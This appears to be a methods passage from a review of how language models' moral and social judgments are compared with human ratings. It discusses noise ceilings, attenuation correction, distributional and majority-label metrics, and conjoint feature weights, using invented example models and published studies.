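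Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, turned this comparison into a measure by counting how many people's ratings must be averaged to beat the model's. He collected new human ratings of English words and compared both these and GPT-4's ratings with published averages. For how concrete a word's meaning is, GPT-4 had a rank correlation of 0.80 and individuals averaged 0.67, but the mean of three people's ratings beat GPT-4. Beating GPT-4 took two people for how related two uses of a word are, and between five and eight, depending on the test, for how much a word sounds like what it means. For how positive or negative a word is, it took 11 people by rank correlation, and no sample in the study beat GPT-4 by Pearson's r.

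*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) compares an automatic fluency score with the consensus of about 80 trained raters, who had scored recordings of people speaking English as a second language. The automatic score correlated with the consensus at 0.82, compared with 0.62 for the average single rater. Uehara also reports a reliability-based ceiling of 0.99, so the "single-human ceiling" in the title is not an upper limit on a scorer's performance. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of about four raters would match the automatic score.

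The study closest to moral judgment is *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). It compared models' estimates with people's average ratings, from 0 to 9, of how appropriate it is to do something in a particular place, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. The study covered 555 scenarios, each with about 40 ratings. GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the human averages by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than any of the 555 participants made. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were each more accurate than at least 98% of participants.

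Strimling and colleagues asked the models to estimate the average rating, but asked participants for their own ratings. They argue that the comparison is still fair because a rating of appropriateness is partly a person's estimate of a shared norm. That is plausible for belching in an elevator, but much less so for a moral question such as whether a woman should report her brother to the police, where someone whose rating differs from the average may disagree with the norm rather than misjudge it. The researchers suggest a future study in which people also predict the average.

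Strimling and colleagues don't report a noise ceiling, but they give a typical standard error of 0.32 for the human averages. Even a perfect forecast of the true averages would therefore miss the measured ones by about 0.26 points, compared with GPT-4.5's 0.68. The same standard error implies that individual ratings of a scenario have an SD of about 2 points, so the average of roughly seven people would be as accurate as GPT-4.5. The models also tended to err in the same direction on the same scenarios, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60. Noise in the human averages would produce correlations of only about 0.1, so most of the overlap comes from mistakes the models share.

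*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) reports both leave-one-out agreement, which shows how well a typical person would score, and the square root of the panel's ICC, which shows how well a perfect predictor would score. The paper calls both figures ceilings, although a model can score above the first. On ratings of how strongly people associate physical features with women and with non-binary people, the 16 models clustered around the typical rater's level or above it.

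### Correcting a correlation for noise

A researcher can also use the ceiling to estimate how well a model would agree with the population averages. This correction for attenuation divides the observed correlation by the ceiling:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the panel mean)

For the model with an observed correlation of 0.38 on the contested set, dividing by the ceiling gives 0.38 / 0.76, or 0.50, which is the correct value. In the street-safety study, an automatic classifier had an observed correlation of 0.26 with the average ratings. Parkinson and colleagues give the ceiling as 0.737, but the square root of their reliability of 0.525 is 0.72. The corrected correlation is therefore 0.26 / 0.72, or 0.36.

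A second classifier, which had done 44% better on a benchmark, scored 0.25 on the same photographs. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that an outside constraint might be limiting both systems. Disagreement between raters can't be that constraint, because both systems reached only about a third of the ceiling it sets.

The correction can produce impossible correlations, above 1. With few scenarios, chance can raise the observed correlation on the contested set to 0.80, which the formula turns into 1.05. The ceiling is a perfect model's expected score, so a model can exceed it by luck or by memorising the panel's published averages, including their noise.

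Low reliability makes the correction especially unstable. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared model judgments with workers' ratings averaged by occupation. The ratings from two halves of the panel correlated at only 0.049, which gives a reliability of 0.093 and a ceiling of about 0.30. The interval for that correlation runs from 0.010 to 0.087, so the ceiling could be from 0.14 to 0.40. The corrected correlation is almost three times as large when divided by 0.14 as when divided by 0.40. The paper warns that the ceiling depends on its assumptions.

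One of those assumptions is that raters' errors are independent of one another and the model's errors. If most participants skim past the word "rightfully" in a scenario about convicted prisoners, both halves of the panel will contain the same mistake, so reliability will look high. A model that makes the same mistake will get credit for agreeing with them. Adding raters would not fix this, because their average would converge on the misreading.

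The correction also treats every difference between raters as noise, including disagreement that persists when researchers ask the same people again. Even a corrected correlation of 1 would show only that the model's scores track the average rating in the population the raters came from.

The model's answers can also be noisy. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how authentic images look, uses √(human reliability × model reliability) as the ceiling when both human and model data are noisy. If a language model's single answers on the contested set had a reliability of 0.8, its ceiling would fall from 0.76 to 0.68. Averaging repeated answers removes this loss. Scoring the average is right for a researcher who will use averages, but someone who asks the model only once gets a noisier answer.

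Parkinson and colleagues recommend reporting the number of ratings per item, the spread of those ratings and the ceiling. They also publish the raw correlation next to the corrected one, so readers can see how much of a high score comes from the correction.

### Reference points for other metrics

Mean squared error (MSE) has a floor instead of a ceiling. A perfect model's MSE against a panel mean is the rater variance divided by the number of raters, which is 0.18 for both the wide set and the contested one. Unlike the ceiling for r, this floor doesn't depend on how far apart the scenarios are. The average squared gap between the mean ratings of two halves of a panel is four times the floor, because each half's mean has twice the noise variance of the full panel's and the gap includes the noise from both. By this calculation, the floor in Dillion and colleagues' study is about 0.02, or 4%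 of Qwen's MSE.

For response distributions, a researcher can calculate the distance between two halves of the human sample, but this too overstates the noise in the full sample. On a Reddit dilemma with 32 verdicts and an evenly split population, the average total variation distance between two halves would be 0.14. The full sample would be an average of 0.10 from a new group of 32 people and 0.07 from a forecast of the exact population shares. Dividing the distance between halves by √2 therefore gives roughly the distance expected for a new group of the same size, and dividing it by 2 gives roughly the distance expected for a perfect forecast.

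When a model is scored against majority labels, the natural comparison is the rate at which one panel's majority matches a second panel's. A model that always gave the population's majority verdict would match a panel's majority at least that often on average. Among moral studies, *Scruples* comes closest to reporting such a ceiling, with an estimated best macro-F1 of 0.707.

Small panels can leave this ceiling very uncertain. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed on 88.1% of labels, and each final label was the majority vote of three annotators. If the population were unanimous on some items and evenly split on the rest, a perfect model would match 88% of the final labels. If the population split about 94 to 6 on every item, a perfect model would match 99%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 88.9% could therefore be at the ceiling or ten points below it. A fourth annotator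 from the same population would match between 88% and 93% of the final labels, so Claude's score is no evidence that it outperforms a person.

The range of possible ceilings is wider when people disagree more. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged which action was preferable in 100 everyday dilemmas. On one set of these decisions, pairs of annotators agreed 65% to 68% of the time, which puts a perfect model's expected accuracy between 66% and 88%. The same annotators agreed almost perfectly, though, about what would benefit the person in the dilemma (a kappa of 0.92).

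Comparing a model's kappa with the raters' own kappa repeats the mistake of comparing a model with one person. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) demonstrates this for quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more heavily. This kappa is close to Lin's concordance, so its ceiling is also about √reliability for a model with the right mean and spread. Uto simulated two raters who scored essays from 0 to 10 with an error SD of 2. Their kappa with each other was 0.68, but a model that gave every essay its true score had a kappa of 0.89 with their average. A model with a kappa of 0.75 with that average would exceed the raters' kappa with each other and still be far from perfect.

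## Why one model gets different scores

Each of the three invented models comes first on at least one measure of agreement with the ten people who judged the six scenarios.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with item means | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.00 | C, B, A |
| Matches with majority labels | 100% | 67% | 50% | A, B, C |
| Matches with individual raters | 83% | 77% | 50% | A, B, C |
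| Average gap between distributions | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.30 | B, A, C |

The models' answers are the same in every row. The order changes because each score ignores a different part of them.

### What each score discards

Model C ranks first by correlation and last by every other metric. Its leniency and narrow spread don't affect its correlation, but it calls three acts acceptable that most people reject, and each of these counts as an error in its accuracy score.

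Suppose a researcher fits a straight line for each model to predict the human shares from the model's shares, then scores the line's predictions instead of the raw answers. Model C's average gap falls from 0.30 to 0 and Model B's from 0.12 to 0.06, but Model A's falls only from 0.17 to 0.16. The models now rank C, B, A, the same order as by correlation. Correlation therefore indicates how closely a model's answers could match human answers after this calibration, while the average gap measures how closely they match without it. GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B also ranked in opposite orders by correlation and by error in the 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues.

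Rescaling barely helps Model A because the model gives the same answer whether 60% or 100% of people approve of an act. Model A still reaches 100% accuracy because both acts are labeled "acceptable", which discards the difference in human approval.

Model A has the higher accuracy, but Model B has the smaller average distributional gap. On the two contested scenarios, Model B's shares are only 0.15 from people's but on the opposite side of 50%, so both count as full errors in the accuracy score. Model A's shares are 0.40 away but on the same side as people's, so neither counts as an error. On the four easy scenarios, Model A is closer, with an average gap of 0.05 compared with 0.10. Model B's overall gap is smaller only because a third of the scenarios are contested. If fewer than one in six were, Model A's would be smaller.

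A model can also match every distribution and still predict individual raters' verdicts less accurately than Model A. If Model D reproduced every human share exactly and predicted each rater's verdict by drawing at random from those shares, it would be right 78% of the time, compared with 83% for Model A.

Total variation distance (TVD) also ignores the order of the possible responses, so on a rating scale it can rank two models differently than earth mover's distance does.

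### What a perfect score implies

A perfect score on one metric sometimes guarantees a perfect score on another. The table applies when humans and models answer on a rating scale and the researcher uses the same rule to turn both sets of answers into majority labels.

| A model that matches... | Item means | Majority labels | Distributions | Individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every individual answer | match | match | match | match |
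| every response distribution | match | match | match | may differ |
| every item mean | match | may differ | may differ | may differ |
| every majority label | may differ | match | may differ | may differ |
| people's ratings with a correlation of 1 | may differ | may differ | may differ | may differ |

With only two possible verdicts, a scenario's mean determines its full distribution, so a model that matches every mean also matches every distribution and majority. Perfect accuracy guarantees only that the human and model shares for each verdict are on the same side of one half, so they can still differ by almost 0.5 on any scenario.

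A close match guarantees much less than an exact one. In scenario 3, 60% of people approve, so a gap above 0.10 can reverse the majority, and Model B's gap of 0.15 does reverse it. On a scale from −4 to +4, a TVD of 0.10 allows the means to differ by as much as 0.8 points, which happens if a tenth of the answers move from one end of the scale to the other.

### Matching verdicts with different weights

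Two judges can agree on verdicts while responding to different features of a case. Machidon and colleagues found a version of this when they asked people and models which principles they had used when their labels matched. Researchers can also test for this without relying on stated reasons, by changing one feature of a scenario and measuring how much the verdicts change.

In this invented example, someone breaks a neighbour's window by accident or on purpose, then admits it or keeps quiet. The table shows the share of "acceptable" answers.

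| Version | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Accident, owns up | 90% | 90% |
| Accident, keeps quiet | 40% | 10% |
| On purpose, owns up | 30% | 40% |
| On purpose, keeps quiet | 10% | 10% |

The model matches the majority on all four versions, with a correlation with people of 0.89 and an average gap of 0.10, but it gives less weight to intent than people do and more to concealment. When an accident becomes a deliberate act, human approval falls by 60 points if the person owns up and by 30 if the person keeps quiet, an average of 45. The model's approval falls by 50 and 0, an average of 25. When the person keeps quiet instead of owning up, approval falls by an average of 35 points for people and 55 for the model.

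*Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) named this average the average marginal component effect (AMCE) and proposed it for conjoint experiments, in which people choose between or rate profiles that differ in several features at once. The researcher sets the features at random, so profiles with and without a given feature are alike on average in every other respect. Subtracting one group's average response from the other's then gives the feature's weight, even if people see very few of the possible profiles. In one of the paper's experiments, 311 people each compared six pairs of imaginary presidential candidates, so they saw at most 3,732 of the 186,624 possible candidates.

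The weight depends on the mix of scenarios. If the person who broke the window owned up in four fifths of the stories, people's weight for intent would be 54 points instead of 45, even though their judgment of each story stayed the same. Hainmueller and colleagues consider this an advantage because researchers can choose a realistic mix. But human and model weights are comparable only if both come from the same scenarios.

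Averaging can also hide disagreement. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) points out that a weight near zero may belong to a feature that matters a great deal, but in opposite directions for different people or in different combinations. According to *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022), a weight's sign can even be the opposite of what most people prefer. Suppose 40 of 100 people always give a donated organ to the younger of two patients. The other 60 prefer the older patient, but age affects their choice only when the two are otherwise alike, which happens in a quarter of the pairs. Being younger then raises a patient's chances by 40 − 15 = 25 points, although most people prefer the older one.

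### MoCa and the limits of borrowed stories

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of weights in *MoCa*. They took 62 moral dilemmas from four published papers, collected 25 yes-or-no answers on whether the act in each was permissible, and had experts mark each dilemma's features, such as whether the harm was avoidable. They ran a separate test on 144 stories about causation.

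Agreement on the moral dilemmas rose from 27% for GPT-2 XL to 37% for the first Claude model, 40% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 42% for GPT-4, but one version of GPT-3.5 (davinci-v3) scored only 20%. The scoring used three labels, including "ambiguous" for any story on which 40% to 60% of people said yes. Since 29 of the 62 stories were ambiguous, a program that always gave that label would have scored 47%, more than any of the models.

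Even within this study, the best model depended on the metric. On the causal stories, GPT-4 had higher agreement than Claude (43% against 36%), but Claude had the smaller average error (0.34 against 0.44).

The models often weighed features of a dilemma differently from people. People judged harm more leniently when the act also saved the person who did it, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were more lenient when the act benefited only others. People usually object more to harm that requires personal force, such as pushing someone, and only those two models did the same. No model clearly preferred harm as a side effect to harm as a means, although the distinction matters to people.

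With so few stories, though, failing to find a preference is weak evidence that none exists. Nie and colleagues also took their stories from existing experiments rather than assigning the features at random, so if avoidable harm and personal force tend to occur in the same stories, each feature's weight will partly reflect the other's effect. In the appendix of *MoCa*, they acknowledge that the selection may have biased the weights, and they treat any interval that includes zero as inconclusive.

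*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* avoided much of this problem by changing one feature of a dilemma at a time. The researchers started with 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule. In each edit, they spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering more vividly, or replaced a stranger with a relative. They then measured how much each edit changed the answers of 22 models and, for 20 dilemmas, the answers of 132 people.

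GPT-4o-mini had the highest verdict agreement (0.65). Across scenarios, its shifts correlated with people's at 0.40 for benefits, 0.50 for suffering and 0.28 for relationships. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, had a verdict agreement of only 0.35, but its shifts correlated with people's more strongly for benefits (0.52) and suffering (0.61), and less strongly for relationships (0.18). The study concludes that agreement on the original dilemmas is largely independent of agreement on the shifts.

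The human data are too limited to show whether that is true. Each person saw one version of each dilemma, so about 33 people judged each version. When opinion is divided, the sampling error in a single shift is about 0.12, at least as large as the average human shift (0.08 to 0.12, depending on the edit). With 20 dilemmas, a correlation of 0.5 has a confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8, which is too wide to tell these two models apart.

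### Direction and size

Researchers can treat the weights for several features as a vector and measure the distance between a model's vector and people's. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) does this with dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit one group or another. It estimates nine weights for each of 52 models, including those for age, number of lives and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and compares them with human weights from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment. The score is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two sets of weights.

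GPT-4 came closest to people, with distances of 0.6 to 0.8 for its 2023 and 2024 versions. It mostly favoured the same groups as people did, but more strongly. Its weights for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. For sparing pedestrians over passengers, its weight was 0.5 and people's was 0.1. It leaned slightly the other way only on physical fitness.

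A distance combines exaggeration and reversal in one number. We can roughly separate the two using the rounded weights that bin Ahmad and Takemoto give for six features on which GPT-4 and people differed. On those six, the distance is about 0.78. Shrinking all of GPT-4's weights to 55% of their size would cut it to about 0.36, so more than half of that distance comes from exaggeration.

The distance is also hard to interpret without a baseline. A program that chose at random would have weights of zero, and its distance from people would be between 1.1 and 1.2, judging from the published human weights. The median distance for the open models was 1.2. Some of them had strong preferences that people don't share, which add more to the distance than having no preferences would. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) applied the same measure to 75 model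 configurations and found that a tenfold increase in size cut the distance by about 21%. That trend alone doesn't show whether larger models exaggerate less or reverse fewer preferences.

*Moral Orientation and Calibration* (Chun, 2026) recommends reporting two scores. One is based on the cosine of the angle between two judges' weight vectors, which is 1 when the judges give features the same relative importance, however strongly they respond. The other is the root-mean-square difference between the weights. In a test of 40 models that rated hate speech, 13 looked well aligned on both scores at the median, but 12 of those had a small difference and a poor angle for at least one category of target.

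The root-mean-square difference reflects direction as well as strength, because it grows as the angle between the two vectors widens. When that angle is 90 degrees or more, the difference is at least as long as either vector, so it can be small only if both judges respond weakly to the features. Comparing the vectors' lengths would separate strength from direction more cleanly.

The same gap between direction and size appears in studies of political preferences. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) used five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to repeat six conjoint studies on topics such as immigration and climate agreements. Each simulated respondent had a real respondent's demographic profile and saw the same choices.

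In all 13 experimental set-ups, all five models passed the tests of how often people chose each feature. They often got the direction of a feature's effect right, but the share of their estimates that fell within the human 95% intervals rarely exceeded 70%. None met the researchers' standard for predicting individual choices.

The test that every model passed was easy. Hung and colleagues required a Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, below 0.3. If people chose one of two feature values 60% of the time, a program that chose between them by coin flip would have a distance of only 0.07.

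### Whistleblowers and their motives

Moral psychologists often want to know what people think of someone's motives as well as the act. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, by Xiaoyan Wu and Jean-Claude Dreher, compares judgments of both. In the paper's scenario, Dr Bauer, a physician, learns that a colleague has billed an insurer for treatments that never took place. Dr Bauer either stays silent or reports the false billing to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

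In earlier research, 125 people in one group and 742 in another had each read one of these four versions. They rated Dr Bauer from 1 to 6 on 16 character traits and four possible motives: duty, a wish to help others, self-interest and a wish to harm others. For each group's materials, Wu and Dreher collected 200 sets of ratings per version from each of five models. They assigned the models ages, genders and student status similar to the participants'.

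The models' average character ratings across the four versions correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95 for the smaller group and 0.75 to 0.94 for the larger group. With only four points, the correlation can be high even when a model misses an important difference. Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.92 in the smaller group but rated the silent physician and the one who went to the newspaper almost identically (4.09 and 4.08), while people rated them 2.70 and 3.38.

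The correlations for the helping motive were even less informative. GPT-4o's was 0.04, with an interval from −0.70 to 0.64. People's four average ratings for this motive were close together, so any correlation with them is unstable. Wu and Dreher therefore rely more on the change in the average rating when Dr Bauer reports the fraud instead of staying silent. The table gives these changes for the smaller group.

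| | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | gpt-oss-120b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +2.61 | +0.62 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +3.93 | +0.62 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +3.52 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −3.07 | −0.31 |
| Harming others | +0.66 | −0.15 | +0.49 | −0.20 | −0.38 | +0.26 |

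Reporting the fraud improved people's view of Dr Bauer's character and sense of duty, and all five models' ratings changed in the same direction. People did not think that reporting showed a greater wish to help others (the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.50 to 0.48), but every model's rating of that wish rose by more than 0.48. People also rated a physician who reported as more hostile, while three of the models gave slightly lower hostility ratings. Calibration can't fix this, because shrinking GPT-4o's +2.60 rise in helping ratings to nearly zero would also erase every other difference in those ratings.

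The newspaper version shows how motives could affect the overall judgment. In the larger group, people rated the character of the physician who went to the press at 2.83, barely above the silent one at 2.64. GPT-4o rated them 4.50 and 2.46, yet its correlation with people's ratings over the four versions was still 0.79. People also rated this physician's desire to harm others at 3.74, while GPT-4o rated it at 1.77. The character judgments therefore agreed only broadly and differed most where people suspected hostility.

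People who saw more hostility also gave lower character ratings, with other motives held constant. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. The people and models rated motives and character together, so the link doesn't show that either judged the motive first. The study also uses only one story. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b gave every version of it an average hostility rating below 2, which leaves little variation for estimating the link.

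Wu and Dreher originally also calculated Tucker's congruence, which measures how similar two profiles of averages are. For the smaller group, the five models scored between 0.943 and 0.956. A program that answered 3.5 to everything would have scored 0.964. Congruence doesn't subtract the mean from each profile first, so any two lists of positive ratings will look alike.

### Choosing a score for a purpose

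Hung and colleagues argue that the evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim, and that meeting an easier standard of evidence can't support a claim that requires a harder one. A rough check that a questionnaire produces plausible answers needs less evidence than an estimate that will replace human data.

If the goal is to rank scenarios by severity, correlation or rank correlation is the right starting point, and Model C is the best of the three. The test scenarios should be as close in severity as the ones the researcher needs to rank. If the ratings themselves will go into an analysis, the researcher must also check their error or calibrate them on other human answers. Otherwise, Model C's leniency will carry over into the analysis.

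A system that must give one verdict per case, such as a filter that flags conduct most people would reject, needs a high match rate, and Model A's is the highest. The match rate should still be reported separately for clear and divided cases.

Someone who wants to show how people's opinions divide should compare distributions, using earth mover's distance if the answers are ordered. Model B is the best choice for this purpose, though a model that states the percentage of people who would give each answer might do better than any model that gives its own answer repeatedly.

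None of the three models can stand in for a particular person, because each makes the same prediction for all ten raters. Model A's 83% would look impressive in a report that omitted this. A test of whether a model can stand in for a person should measure how well it predicts which raters differ from the item mean, and in which direction.

To explain why people judge as they do, a researcher needs scenarios that differ in known ways, and must compare the direction and size of each feature's effect between people and the model. If the explanation involves motives or other beliefs, the model must also match people's ratings of those. The six scenarios can't test any of the three models for this purpose because nobody recorded which features the scenarios share.
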